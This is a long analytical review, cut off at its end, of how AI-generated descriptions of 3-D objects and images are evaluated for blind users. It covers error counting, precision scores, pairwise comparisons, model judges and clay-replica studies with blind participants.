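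Other complaints concern qualities that sighted raters are badly placed to judge. GPT-4o compared the bacteriophage to a spider, which probably helps anyone who has seen a picture of a spider but confused P3, who had never touched one. P4 received so much redundant information that it was "hard to locate key details". A sighted rater can skim a long description for the important part, while a screen reader presents it in order. Adding detail can only help a description's completeness score, and none of the five scales directly penalizes length, so a developer who tried to raise the 4.11 could easily make P4's problem worse.

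The participants' satisfaction isn't good evidence of accuracy either. P3 explained that he used the descriptions as "indirect verification", assuming that little was wrong if they roughly matched his own understanding. This method can catch a mismatch, such as when GPT-4o describes a cylinder to someone who expected an ellipse, but it misses an invented part that the user expected to be there.

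## The case for counting errors

Someone who checks a description claim by claim can report, for example, that 3 of its 20 claims are false, and identify them. A blind programmer can't work out how many parts of a description are invented from *A11yShape*'s mean rating of 4.52 for avoiding hallucinations.

Counting errors makes the result easier to dispute. If a rater gives a description of a toolbox a 4, nobody else can tell whether she noticed that it mentions a padlock the toolbox doesn't have. If she instead marks "padlock" as false, anyone with the toolbox can check her decision, and the developer knows what went wrong. She also doesn't have to decide whether misplaced hinges belong under hallucinations or spatial relationships, because every false claim goes in the same column.

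A count also has a unit, which makes it easier to compare across studies than a rating. Two studies' average ratings of captions by the UpDown model differed by a whole point, and there is no way to convert one scale into the other. An average of 0.8 false details per description should mean the same thing in any studies that define a detail in the same way.

### A points scheme for 3-D objects

Researchers still use a counting scheme from *PointLLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). PointLLM is a language model that receives a 3-D object as a cloud of 8,192 coloured points instead of pictures. To test it, people counted the correct and false details in captions of 200 objects. They inspected each object in an online explorer and didn't know which captions came from which model or from a person.

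The supplement to *PointLLM* gives the rules:

- Each distinct correct detail earns a correctness point. A black tyre earns two, one for the tyre and one for its colour.
- A partly correct detail earns a fraction of a point. "A cartoon figure" earns 0.5 if the object is a cartoon horse.
- Each wrong detail adds a hallucination point. Two yellow tyres in place of four black ones add two, for the colour and the number.
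- Raters penalize the same mistake only once and skip any claim they can't settle.

In *PiSA*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the correctness half of the scheme to evaluate a retrained version of PointLLM, and also gave points for position and geometry. In their example of partial credit, describing a dinosaur as "a creature resembling a lizard" earns 0.75. Their human results include no hallucination points, so a model could raise its score by writing more, however much of the extra text was false.

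*PointLLM* combines the two totals into a precision score, C/(C+H), where C is the sum of the correctness points for all descriptions and H is the sum of the hallucination points. Suppose a model describes the toolbox like this: "A grey container with a flat lid, a red handle and three latches. A padlock hangs from the front." The toolbox actually has a blue handle and two latches.

| Detail | Correctness | Hallucination |
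| --- | --- | --- |
| container (it is a toolbox) | 0.5 | |
| grey | 1 | |
| lid | 1 | |
| flat | 1 | |
| handle | 1 | |
| red | | 1 |
| latches | 1 | |
| three | | 1 |
| padlock | | 1 |
| **Total** | **5.5** | **3** |

Precision is 5.5/(5.5+3), or about 65%.

One of the scoring rules in *PointLLM* is lenient towards invented details. It gives two correctness points for a real black tyre but only one hallucination point for a black tyre that doesn't exist. If a caption mentions one real black tyre and one imaginary black wing, half of its details are false, but its precision is 2/(2+1), or 67%.

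### What the formula leaves out

Like any measure of precision, C/(C+H) does not count omissions. The description above already leaves out the toolbox's hinges, tray, rubber feet and label slot, yet shortening it to "A grey container with a flat lid" would raise its precision to 100%.

Xu and colleagues' results show the same effect. They had the larger version of PointLLM caption the objects normally and then in no more than 20 words.

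| Captions | Correctness points | Hallucination points | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointLLM-13B | 3.10 | 0.84 | 78.75% |
| PointLLM-13B, at most 20 words | 2.12 | 0.39 | 84.39% |
| Human annotators | 2.67 | 0.22 | 92.46% |

The short captions contained about a third fewer correct details, but their precision was almost six points higher. The correctness points show this loss, so readers should always look at them alongside precision. But the correctness points don't measure recall, because three correct details might cover everything worth saying about a plain ball and very little of a sailing ship.

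The choice of what to count can also change whether the model or the human ranks higher. Xu and colleagues report that PointLLM beat the human annotators on 55% of the objects and lost on 35%, but they compared only correctness points. The human captions contained about a quarter as many false details as PointLLM's, so they had much higher precision.

A newer model shows the same split. *PointLLM-R* (2026) adds step-by-step reasoning to PointLLM and reports the best captioning results on every metric it used. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) rescored captions from both models with three AI models as judges. All three gave PointLLM-R higher precision but fewer correctness points than the smaller PointLLM. Its captions seem to be more accurate partly because they describe less.

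To measure omissions, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 list the details in one human caption per object and calculate the share that the model's caption matched. This score fell only from 48.15 to 44.27 when PointLLM's captions were cut to 20 words, probably because the human captions didn't mention most of the lost details. A reference caption can also be wrong. Guo and colleagues found one that called a cardboard box a truck, so an accurate description would lose points for omitting the truck.

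### Not seen, or seen and left out

A completeness rating can't show why a feature is missing. The model may have failed to detect it, or it may have detected it and left it out of the description. A developer might fix the second problem by asking for more detail, but that wouldn't help with the first.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, tried to separate the two. They had nine models dating from 2017 to 2025 describe 200 images in one sentence each. Half the images came from MS COCO and half were film frames showing complex interactions between people. Twenty people also described each image, and others voted for the best description. The study counted an object as relevant if it appeared in both the winning description and the image.

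When one of the five newer models left out a relevant object, the researchers asked it about the place where the object was. For example, they might ask whether the person beside the wall had anything in their hands and, if so, what it was. The answers determined the type of error:

| Finding | Type of error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model doesn't detect the object | Detection | A 2017 model misses a flashlight |
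| It detects the object but misnames it | Recognition | Gemini takes a wall lamp for a second gun |
| It names the object correctly but had left it out | Scene understanding | Gemini recognises a hospital ward but doesn't mention it |
| It mentions something that is neither there nor a misnamed object | Hallucination | A 2017 model adds a frisbee |

This separates an invented padlock from a latch wrongly described as a padlock. Under *PointLLM*'s rules, either error would add one hallucination point.

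The four older models made every type of error more often on the film frames than on the MS COCO images. The five newer ones, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made few errors of any type on either set and hardly any hallucinations. That is a real improvement, since the film frames were chosen to be difficult. But the researchers asked these models for a single sentence and told them to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene, so the models had little opportunity to invent anything.

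The split between the two kinds of omission is also less certain than it appears in the table. A question about someone's hands directs the model to a spot it may have overlooked the first time, so it may not have seen some of the objects it "saw and left out" while it was writing. For the older models, the researchers looked at what the object detector had found instead of asking questions, so the comparison across the decade combines two methods.

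### Counting wrong sentences and wrong words

Detailed descriptions contain more errors. In *AlignBench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had five crowdworkers mark each sentence of a description as correct, incorrect or unknown. "Unknown" was for claims that couldn't be checked against the image, such as a smell or an object too small to recognise. The researchers combined the answers by majority vote, reviewed them and excluded the unknowns, which left 89,473 sentences.

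They also labelled *spans*, the specific words that are wrong, and sorted the errors into types such as attribute, number and direction. Span labels are more useful to a developer, but Saito and colleagues warn that they are more subjective. Everyone can agree that "The lid has a red handle" is incorrect when the handle is blue, but one person might mark only "red" as the error and another might mark "red handle".

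The group's larger dataset, *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models. They collected labels for about 104,000 sentences and found errors in 6.5% of those by GPT-5, compared with 26.6% of those by ShareGPT, an older model. At GPT-5's rate, about a third of six-sentence descriptions would contain at least one incorrect sentence if errors were independent. This is compatible with Murlidaran and Eckstein's result, because a single sentence about the main event gives a model far fewer chances to make an error.

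Whether errors are counted per sentence or per description affects which model looks better. In *AlignBench*, 8.2% of GPT-4o's sentences were incorrect, compared with 8.5% for CogVLM, an open model. But GPT-4o wrote 6.4 sentences per image and CogVLM wrote 3.7, so GPT-4o averaged about 0.5 incorrect sentences per description and CogVLM about 0.3. Individual sentences from the two models are about equally reliable, but someone who needs a whole description without errors would be better off with CogVLM, if they can accept less detail.

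Sentence counts also treat a sentence with one wrong colour the same as a sentence with four imaginary objects. A model could lower its error rate by splitting its text into shorter sentences without correcting anything.

### Models that do the counting

Checking every claim is slow, so researchers often use models as judges. *PointLLM-R* used four. Iskandar and colleagues used three to score captions of 3,000 objects, 15 times as many as people had scored for *PointLLM*. Their judges received eight pictures of each object but no reference caption, and used nearly the same points scheme.

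Such counts are only useful if the judges agree with careful people, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *PointLLM* reports that its first author checked 50 of GPT-4's verdicts on whether two phrases named the same type of object and agreed with all of them. But 50 agreements are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, and matching two names is much easier than counting the false details in a paragraph. Guo and colleagues later saw a newer model, GPT-4o, mark "mug" as wrong because the reference said "cup".

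A judge can also find omissions that aren't there. In an example from *PiSA*, GPT-4o compares a description of a toy pony with reference notes on six aspects. The notes on spatial relations are blank because the pony is the only object. GPT-4o still gives the description 0 out of 100 for that aspect because the description contains no spatial details.

*AlignBench* and *HalDec-Bench* test judges on a much larger scale. Each judge scores sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the image. The benchmarks then measure how often a correct sentence scores higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. In *HalDec-Bench*, GPT-5 reached 85.4% on ShareGPT's sentences but only 60.4% on Gemini 3's, where the best of the 21 judges reached 62.2%. Better captioning models make subtler mistakes that are harder for judges to find. Newer judges will probably do better on these sentences,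 but they will also have to assess the errors of newer captioning models.

Judges give higher scores to sentences near the start of a description, whether or not those sentences are correct. They are also poor at spotting errors in their own descriptions. In *AlignBench*, GPT-4o scored 75.8% on ShareGPT's sentences but 58.2% on its own, so a developer shouldn't let a model count its own errors. Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder still. The best of the four models tested on this scored 24.2% on average, even though the prompt stated that the sentence contained an error.

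All these figures measure agreement with human labels, which makes the case for replacing people with judges partly circular. If three of the five crowdworkers overlook an error and the reviewers don't catch it, the sentence goes into the dataset as correct, and a judge that flags the error is then marked wrong. If each worker has a 40% chance of spotting a subtle error, a majority of five will spot it only 32% of the time, so voting makes the labels worse in the cases where a judge would help most. The researchers also set aside sentences that were hard to decide, so the judges' results apply to the clearer cases.

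Murlidaran and Eckstein measured overall accuracy with an automatic score for how similar two descriptions are in meaning. The score correlated better with individual human raters than the raters did with one another, but this is a low bar because individual ratings are noisy. If raters correlate at 0.5 with one another and their errors are independent, a perfect measure would correlate at about 0.71 with each of them, so a measure that reached only 0.55 would still exceed the correlation between raters. The validation may also be out of date, because the researchers checked the score on descriptions by three of the older models, then used it for all nine, including GPT-5.1.

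### One model, five counts

The strongest argument for counting errors is that it should make results from different studies comparable. Captions from the smaller version of PointLLM can be used to test this, because several groups have applied versions of the same scheme to them.

| Who counted | Correctness points | Hallucination points | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, Xu and colleagues | 3.04 | 0.66 | 82.14% |
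| People, Guo and colleagues | 4.56 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Iskandar and colleagues | 4.26 | 2.12 | 66.75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Iskandar and colleagues | 3.37 | 1.95 | 63.30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Iskandar and colleagues | 2.75 | 1.99 | 58.08% |

Guo and colleagues' raters gave 50% more correctness points than Xu and colleagues' raters, probably in part because they also gave points for position and geometry. The three judges scored the same captions, yet their precision scores differ by almost nine points. The judges also found about three times as many hallucinations as the people in the original study. The larger set of objects may explain some of that gap. For the rest, either the people missed a lot of errors or the judges marked true details as false, and the totals can't show which.

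Rankings are more stable than scores. All three judges ranked the five models in Iskandar and colleagues' main comparison in the same order for precision. But they rated the larger PointLLM slightly above the smaller one, whereas the human raters had put the smaller one ahead. Counts from different studies can therefore be compared only if the same people or judges made them, following the same rules.

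Much of the variation comes from splitting the text into details, which takes judgment. Iskandar and colleagues' instructions to the judges include a scored example, a caption of a green cartoon character. The explanation lists three faults in the caption: the character has no visible antennae, no visible eyes, and a shape that isn't entirely smooth. The caption gets 2 hallucination points for these faults and 3.5 correctness points, for a precision of 64%. A judge that gave a full point for each fault would get 54%.

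The same instructions tell judges to give few or no hallucination points for uncertain wording such as "possibly". This is reasonable, since a reader who hears "possibly a padlock" knows the padlock may not be there. But a model could then raise its precision by hedging everything.

*PointLLM* also had its raters do more than add up details. Their rules called for a range of scores within each group of captions, and a final review adjusted the scores to separate better captions from worse ones. This lets some of the raters' overall impression back into the scores, though counting is supposed to keep it out. The scheme gives every full error the same weight, so an imaginary padlock lowers the score as much as a miscounted latch.

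Studies like *A11yShape* use ratings mainly because counting errors costs more. Its 15 raters gave about 600 scores in total, while the crowdworkers for *AlignBench* made more than 400,000 decisions. Murlidaran and Eckstein say that questioning each model by hand limited them to 200 images. Counting also costs more as models improve, because errors become rarer. At GPT-5's error rate of 6.5%, people have to check about 1,500 sentences to find 100 incorrect ones. Using model judges instead saves the most money with the best captioning models, but the judges are also most likely to miss those models' errors.

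## The case for comparing descriptions side by side

Counting the errors in a description is slow, and rating it works well only if people agree on what a 4 means. Both problems shrink if raters see two descriptions of the same object and pick the better one. A strict rater might give two descriptions of a toolbox a 3 and a 2 while a lenient one gives them a 5 and a 4, but both would pick the first. Comparisons therefore don't need the adjustment for strictness that ICBench's ratings did. The difficulty of the object also cancels out, because it is the same for both descriptions.

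Small differences are easier to see side by side. Suppose two descriptions are identical except that one adds a padlock. A rater who sees them an hour apart could easily give both a 4. If she sees them together, the padlock is the only difference, so she has good reason to check it. Comparison should also help with omissions, because when one description mentions the rubber feet, the rater can notice that the other doesn't. If both leave out the tray, though, comparing them won't help her notice that it's missing.

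Developers also tend to need comparative answers, such as whether the code improved GPT-4o's descriptions in *A11yShape*.

### Cap3D against human captions

*Scalable 3D Captioning with Pretrained Models* (Luo, Rockwell and colleagues, 2023) compared crowdworkers' captions with those from Cap3D, a pipeline that merges captions of eight views of an object. Other crowdworkers saw the eight views and two captions in random order. They rated which caption better described the object's type, appearance and structure, on a scale from 1 (left much better) to 5 (right much better), with 3 for a tie. The instructions prioritized accuracy, then informative detail, then brevity.

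In the test, workers made 36,000 judgments on 22,000 objects. They preferred Cap3D's caption 52.3% of the time and the human one 37.8% of the time, and called the rest ties. Comparisons cost about $20 per thousand, and all the paper's tests together cost $1,800.

Another of these tests detected a very small difference. Cap3D normally generates five captions per view and uses a separate program to pick the best one before merging. Workers compared its captions with ones made without that filter and preferred the filtered version 40.8% to 35.2%. The average answer was 0.06 points away from a tie, with a margin of error of 0.015. A panel the size of *A11yShape*'s could not have detected such a small gap, although much of the test's sensitivity came from its 29,000 judgments rather than from comparison itself.

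Quick judgments can also be careless. Some workers passed the hidden test questions and then always chose the same number, or always the shorter or longer caption. Luo and colleagues searched for these workers by hand, banned them and discarded their answers. But workers who only tended to prefer longer captions would have been hard to catch, and their preference could have favoured Cap3D, whose captions were usually longer than the human ones.

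### Asking about hallucinations separately

A year later, Luo, Johnson and Lee, who had all worked on Cap3D, reported in *View Selection for 3D Captioning via Diffusion Ranking* (2024) that many of its captions contained invented details. They traced the problem to unusual views that the captioning model misinterpreted. Their method, DiffuRank, ranks 28 views by how well they represent the object and sends the best six to GPT-4 Vision, which writes a single caption.

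This time the raters answered two separate questions: which caption more accurately described the object's type, appearance and structure, and which was less prone to incorrect information or hallucinations. Each question received over 10,000 answers covering 4,000 objects. The table shows how often raters preferred DiffuRank's captions and how often the alternative. The remaining answers were ties.

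| Alternative | Quality: DiffuRank / alternative | Fewer hallucinations: DiffuRank / alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human captions | 62.1% / 31.9% | 46.4% / 39.9% |
| Cap3D | 60.2% / 32.7% | 63.9% / 25.8% |
| GPT-4 Vision, all 28 views | 43.6% / 37.9% | 47.2% / 35.1% |
| GPT-4 Vision, six worst-ranked views | 52.0% / 31.1% | 57.0% / 30.1% |

Raters here compared human captions and Cap3D's with DiffuRank's, but not with each other. Both did about equally badly on quality. On hallucinations, the human captions nearly matched DiffuRank's, while Cap3D's lost by a wide margin. This indirect evidence means that Cap3D probably invented more than people did, even though its captions had beaten theirs in 2023. It also suggests that the 2023 test missed a serious weakness because it asked only one question, despite instructions that put accuracy first.

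The last two rows show that a VLM's hallucinations depend on which views it gets. GPT-4 Vision hallucinated more with all 28 views than with six good ones.

In *ImageInWords*, Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) asked raters five questions about each pair of long photo descriptions. One was about hallucinations, and another was about comprehensiveness, meaning whether the description covers all the key information and objects. The other three were about specificity, the opening summary and how human the writing seemed. For each question, raters could call either description "substantially" or "marginally" better, or choose neutral.

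The researchers had people correct and extend machine-written drafts, then compared the results with human descriptions from two earlier datasets, DCI and DOCCI. The new descriptions did better on both comprehensiveness and hallucinations. They then trained the same small VLM on each of the three datasets and compared the resulting models. The figures below are the share of raters' answers that favoured the model trained on the new data, minus the share that favoured the model trained on DCI or DOCCI.

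| Rival model's training data | Comprehensiveness | Hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCI | +42 | −9 |
| DOCCI | +4 | −7 |

The model trained on the new data covered more but seems to have invented more too. The paper's abstract gives only its average lead across all five questions and both rivals, which was 31 points. Asking separate questions made the trade-off visible, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge it in the body of the paper, where they call it relatively small. The evidence for it is also thin, since a test on 100 images would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

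They also made the work much slower, because comparing two long descriptions means checking both against the picture, while short captions can be compared quickly. Each comparison took 15 to 20 minutes, so a hundred pairs would take one person at least 25 hours.

### Whether people agree more when they compare

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rating against comparison. Eight people did three tasks with ten questions each. They rated how well a caption matched its image from 1 to 5, chose which of two captions for different images better matched its own image, and chose the better of two captions for the same image.

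The ratings varied a lot from person to person. One caption got a 1 from three people, a 2 from three others and a 5 from the remaining two. The average correlation between two raters was 0.654. In the comparisons, pairs of raters gave the same answer 95% of the time for different images and 90% of the time for the same image.

A correlation can't be compared with a percentage, so the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices between pairs of captions. If someone rated one caption 4 and another 2, that counted as choosing the first. They left out ties, which makes the ratings look better, because a tie means the rater failed to distinguish the two captions.

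| Task | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, turned into comparisons | 85% | 0.69 |
| Captions of different images | 95% | 0.85 |
| Captions of the same image | 90% | 0.78 |

Comparison did better, but the questions weren't equally hard. In the task with different images, earlier quality ratings of the two captions differed by an average of 2.57 points, so most of the choices were obvious. The same-image task is a fairer test, with an average difference of 1.16 points. But of the 45 possible pairs of the ten rated captions, eight are closer in quality than any pair in the same-image task. People disagree most about close pairs, so some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.78 probably comes from the choice of captions.

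The sample is also very small. Only 4 of the 80 answers in the same-image task went against the majority, so a few different answers would have changed the result noticeably. Comparing also saved little time, taking about 9.5 seconds per question against 10.2 for rating. Half the participants were slower at comparing captions of the same image than at rating.

Averaging also removed much of the noise in the ratings. The eight people's mean scores correlated at 0.93 with the earlier ratings, even though individuals often disagreed. Comparison is therefore most useful when only one or two people judge each description. None of the three tasks separated inventions from omissions, so the study doesn't show whether comparison makes people agree more about either.

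### Separate choices in BioCAP

BioCAP is a model trained on images of organisms with machine-written captions. In *BIOCAP*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people compare three ways of writing those captions: a basic prompt, a prompt that asked for distinctive traits, and a fuller method that also supplied example captions and descriptions from Wikipedia. The 16 participants were an ecologist and 15 computer science students. For each of 200 images, two people independently chose the best of three captions.

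Raters chose separately on each of four qualities. "Groundedness" meant that the caption matched features visible in the image, which is close to avoiding inventions. "Completeness" meant that it covered the two or three most salient visible aspects. That definition gives raters a rough idea of which omissions matter, which *A11yShape*'s scale does not specify.

Raters chose the fuller method's caption 82.4% of the time for groundedness and 87.3% for completeness. The two raters picked the same caption 66.5% of the time for groundedness, 78.8% for completeness, and 72.5% across all four qualities. Zhang and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, based on a statistic that corrects for chance.

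These agreement rates are less impressive given how often one method won. Suppose two people picked each method's captions at the published rates for groundedness (82.4%, 11.9% and 5.7%) without looking at the image. They would agree about 70% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.119² + 0.057² ≈ 0.70. The real raters agreed slightly less often. On completeness, the same calculation gives 77%, close to the raters' actual agreement of 78.8%. The raters clearly favoured one method overall, but there is little sign that they agreed on which images were the exceptions. A developer could reasonably adopt the fuller method on this evidence, but couldn't rely on one person's choices to find the captions that need fixing.

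### An order without a level

A description can win every comparison and still have many errors. If one description of the toolbox invents a padlock and another invents a padlock, a chain and a set of wheels, the first should win on hallucinations, but a blind reader would still believe the toolbox has a padlock. Likewise, BioCAP's 82.4% for groundedness doesn't show how many of the winning captions contain something false.

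Win rates don't show how large a difference is. In *ImageInWords*, human descriptions beat GPT-4V's by 59 points on hallucinations and by 35 on comprehensiveness. The larger lead on hallucinations doesn't necessarily mean that inventing was GPT-4V's bigger problem, because one extra invention in most descriptions would produce a large lead, while huge omissions in a few descriptions would produce a small one. Letting raters call a description "substantially better" helps a little, but then they have to agree on what "substantially" means, which is the problem that comparison was supposed to avoid.

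In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn preferences into distances, and Minni and colleagues cite his theory in support of comparison. In its simplest form, each description has a position on a scale, and people's impressions of it vary randomly around that position. The more often people prefer one description to another, the further apart the two must be. In the main Cap3D test, workers chose Cap3D in 58% of the judgments that weren't ties, which puts it about 0.2 standard deviations ahead of the human captions. But moving every description up or down the scale by the same amount wouldn't change the win rates, so the distances can't show whether the descriptions as a group are accurate. Finding that out requires counting errors in at least some of them.

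### One choice for everything, and many pairs

Many studies still ask for a single overall choice. In *Visual Fact Checker* (2024), Ge, Zeng and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the better of two captions based on correctness, detail and fluency together. The workers preferred the researchers' own captions to those of five rivals, but the result doesn't show whether this was because the captions had fewer inventions, covered more or read better. Two workers can also agree on every fact in the picture and still choose different captions, because one minds inventions and the other minds omissions.

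The number of judgments grows quickly as systems are added. The same study compared one system with five others on 100 images, with three workers per comparison, for a total of 1,500 judgments. It didn't compare those five with one another, so the results don't directly show which of them came second. Comparing all six systems with each other would mean 15 pairs and 4,500 judgments, whereas rating each caption on one scale would take 1,800. In general, *n* systems form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems form 45. Asking separately about inventions and omissions doubles the number of answers.

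Researchers can limit the number of comparisons by testing every system against the same baseline, as in the DiffuRank tests. The baseline has to be close in quality to the systems. If two new VLMs both beat an old one 98% of the time, researchers learn almost nothing about which of the two invents fewer features.

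## The case for testing descriptions with blind users

The people who rate descriptions, count their errors or compare them can usually see the object, but many of the people who rely on the descriptions can't. If a description calls a toolbox a grey box with a flat lid and a handle but leaves out its rubber feet, a sighted rater can look at the toolbox, agree with every word and give a high score. A blind designer who wants to add wheels needs to know about the feet, and because the description doesn't mention them, she asks for wheels where the feet already are.

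Kim and colleagues argue that sighted raters judge the wrong thing, because they check whether the text matches the object, while the designer needs to understand the object well enough to change it. Kim, the blind co-author of A11yShape, makes 3-D models himself.

### Clay replicas from error-free scripts

The research began with a pilot in which 12 sighted people each described two 3-D models to Kim. The objects came from Thingiverse, a website where people share designs for 3-D printing, and ranged from a capybara to a bolt. Kim asked questions and shaped each object in clay. The describers couldn't see the clay, so they couldn't correct him.

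All 12 describers started with an overview, then named the parts and used those names as reference points. They used geometric terms such as "rectangular prism", comparisons with everyday things, and references to the body, such as holding the object like a cup. Kim and colleagues turned these descriptions into scripts for the main study. Each script covered every part the pilot's describer had mentioned and described it in several ways. They wrote extra passages, partly with ChatGPT, to fill gaps, and a sighted researcher checked them for accuracy.

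Ten blind or low-vision (BLV) people then took Kim's place. Each heard an overview, asked questions and built the object in clay, while a sighted researcher played an AI assistant and answered only from the script. Nine people built two objects and one built one, making 19 replicas. After each replica, they rated their confidence in their understanding from 1 to 7 and proposed a change to the object, worded as a request to an AI system.

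The scripts were meant to contain no hallucinations, so the study tests whether people can work from true descriptions. If they can't, making VLMs more accurate won't be enough.

### The use-to-editing gap

All ten participants found the overviews overwhelming, yet nearly all wanted more detail. One of them, M5, estimated it might take three pages of text to convey what a sighted person gets in 15 seconds. M4, who had made 3-D models before losing his sight, asked how many polygons made up the top of a skull. The script didn't include the number, and he was surprised that anyone would leave out something so basic.

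The missing details mattered most when participants had to propose a change. Six of the ten became unsure what to ask for, because they realised they didn't know whether the object already had features that would clash with their idea. M5 wondered whether a model of the US Supreme Court building had any writing on it. M3 said the text was "great" as an image description but lacked information she needed to create a model.

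Kim and colleagues call this the *use-to-editing gap*. A true description can give a reader a correct general impression of an object without telling her enough to edit it. To edit it, she has to know about every feature the change might affect, including those she never thought to ask about.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a false negative. The toolbox's rubber feet hardly matter to someone choosing between toolboxes but matter a great deal to someone adding wheels. The completeness scale in *A11yShape* covers all "significant" features without specifying a task, although which features are significant depends on what the reader plans to do.

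### Four ways to fail

Kim and colleagues distinguish four failures:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Can a sighted rater see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description states something false | An app calls canned pears peaches | Yes |
| Completeness | It leaves out a detail the reader needs | The script doesn't give the skull's polygon count | Yes, if the rater knows what the reader needs |
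| Expression | It is true, but the wording doesn't give the reader the right shape | M5 can't tell whether a fox-like figure has one tail or several | Rarely |
| Navigation | The information is available, but the reader never reaches it | M1 assumes that a dragon has no claws | Not from the text alone |

The pear example comes from a survey in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026), because error-free scripts couldn't produce an accuracy failure. M5's trouble with the tail comes close to Kim and colleagues' definition of an expression failure, though they don't label it as one. The overview compared the tail to "curled, overlapping petals or waves". M5 asked whether the pieces were joined to each other or were separate tails attached to the animal's back, and the researcher could only repeat the script.

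The dragon example is harder to classify, and Kim and colleagues use it to illustrate both missing information and navigation problems. The overview mentions the dragon's horns and legs but not its claws. If the rest of the script mentioned claws, M1 had a navigation problem. If it didn't, the information was missing. M1 couldn't tell which, because either way he heard nothing about claws and assumed the dragon had none.

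Kim and colleagues' claim in their abstract that evaluation focused on accuracy "cannot detect" any of the four failures is too broad. Such an evaluation is meant to find false statements, and a sighted rater who can see the pears will reject "peaches". A rater who only checks for false statements will miss omissions, but a panel that also scores completeness, as A11yShape's did, might catch them.

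The paper's conclusion makes a similarly broad statement about sighted experts, but then calls only expression and navigation failures "invisible" to anyone who doesn't watch a BLV person at work. This narrower claim is much more convincing. A rater who can see the fox-like figure already knows what the petals refer to, so the comparison seems clear. A rater who reads the whole script will always reach the claws, and so won't notice if a BLV user would have trouble finding them.

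Even so, the narrower claim rests on argument rather than a measured difference. Kim and colleagues didn't have a sighted panel rate the scripts, so they can't show that highly rated descriptions led to poor replicas. Fifteen raters using A11yShape's five scales could have provided those ratings.

### Confident and wrong

A cheaper approach would be to ask blind readers whether they understood. The replicas suggest that this is risky. A sighted researcher compared each one with the original and scored it from 1 to 7, once for the individual parts and once for how they fit together. These are the results for four of the ten participants:

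| Participant | Object | Confidence | Individual parts | How parts fit together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M6 | Lizard | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| M6 | Paris building | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| M9 | Human foot | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| M9 | Universal joint | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| M4 | Gear bearing | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| M4 | Skull | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| M2 | Charger mount | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| M2 | Hip and pelvis | 2 | 2 | 6 |

M6 and M9 rated their confidence at 7, the highest possible, for all four of their objects, and all four replicas got the lowest possible scores. Nobody else in the main study chose a 7. If the researchers had relied on self-reports, the two people with the worst replicas would have appeared to be the most successful.

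The other eight participants judged their own work more accurately. Across their 15 replicas, confidence correlated at about 0.65 with the score for individual parts, but only at about 0.12 with the score for how the parts fit together. They seem to have had some sense of whether they understood a wing or a leg, but little sense of whether they had put it in the right place. These figures are rough because there were so few participants.

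Kim's own confidence ratings from the pilot also matched his replicas better than those of M6 and M9 did. He rated his confidence 7 five times, and each time the replica scored 7 for how its parts fitted together. But he had experience with this kind of work, while M6 and M9 had no modelling or technical experience, and his describers could answer freely instead of reading from a script. M6 and M9 may also have meant by their ratings that they had done all they could, and Kim and colleagues collected the ratings to start a discussion, not to measure anything. The mismatch between M6 and M9's confidence and their replicas is still a good reason to test what readers understand as well as ask them.

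### A test in two phases

Kim and colleagues propose a test for any system that describes 3-D models. In the first phase, a BLV participant explores an object through its description, then shows what they understood, for example by building it in clay. An assessor looks for mistakes and gaps in the individual parts, then in how the parts fit together. These mistakes and gaps are again false positives and false negatives, but in the participant's idea of the object instead of the text. For example, M5's Supreme Court had two columns at the entrance instead of a full row, merged the building's wings with its centre, and lacked the walls beside the stairs.

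In the second phase, the participant gets a goal, such as adding wheels to the toolbox, and has to specify the change. The assessor checks two things:

- **Is the request specific enough?** It should identify the right part and be precise enough to carry out without further questions.
- **Does it allow for neighbouring parts?** A request for wheels should deal with the rubber feet. M7 wanted a larger prosthetic hand with more space between the fingers, but couldn't explain how the size of the hand would affect the spacing.

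The assessor then traces problems in the second phase back to the first. If someone understood a part but can't specify a change to it, the likely cause is a navigation failure. If someone overlooks a neighbouring part, they probably had a wrong or incomplete idea of the object from the start. Each diagnosis suggests a different fix. A system that states falsehoods or omits details may need the object's full geometry instead of a few pictures. A system with expression failures could describe the same part in several ways, and one with navigation failures could start from the user's goal and describe the relevant parts first.

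In practice, the causes may be hard to separate. The overview of the Supreme Court mentioned both a row of columns and a wing on either side, but M5's replica still got them wrong. So an error in a replica doesn't prove that the description left something out. M5 may have forgotten the columns or decided that two were enough to represent the row. Kim and colleagues recommend interviews to find out, but they haven't yet tried the full procedure. They publish scores for the replicas but only quotations for the proposed edits.

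The paper reports other limits. One sighted researcher scored all the replicas, and nobody checked whether a second person would agree. The objects were too varied for a systematic comparison between participants, and only two of the ten had used 3-D modelling tools before. When a script had no answer, the researcher declined to give one, whereas a real VLM might have invented something, so the study can't show how BLV people would deal with invented details.

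A poor clay replica can also result from poor sculpting. Researchers could measure this effect by having some participants handle a printed copy of the object before sculpting. If M6's lizard still scored 1 after she had handled the copy, the description would not explain the low score. The case that the description caused her low score would be much stronger than it is now if the new lizard scored 6.

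### Checking without sight

Errors would matter less if blind readers could catch them. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, about how they check the output of apps that read text and describe scenes. Their methods were resourceful:

- **Prior knowledge.** One person tried an app in a familiar bar and knew that it had listed brands the bar didn't sell.
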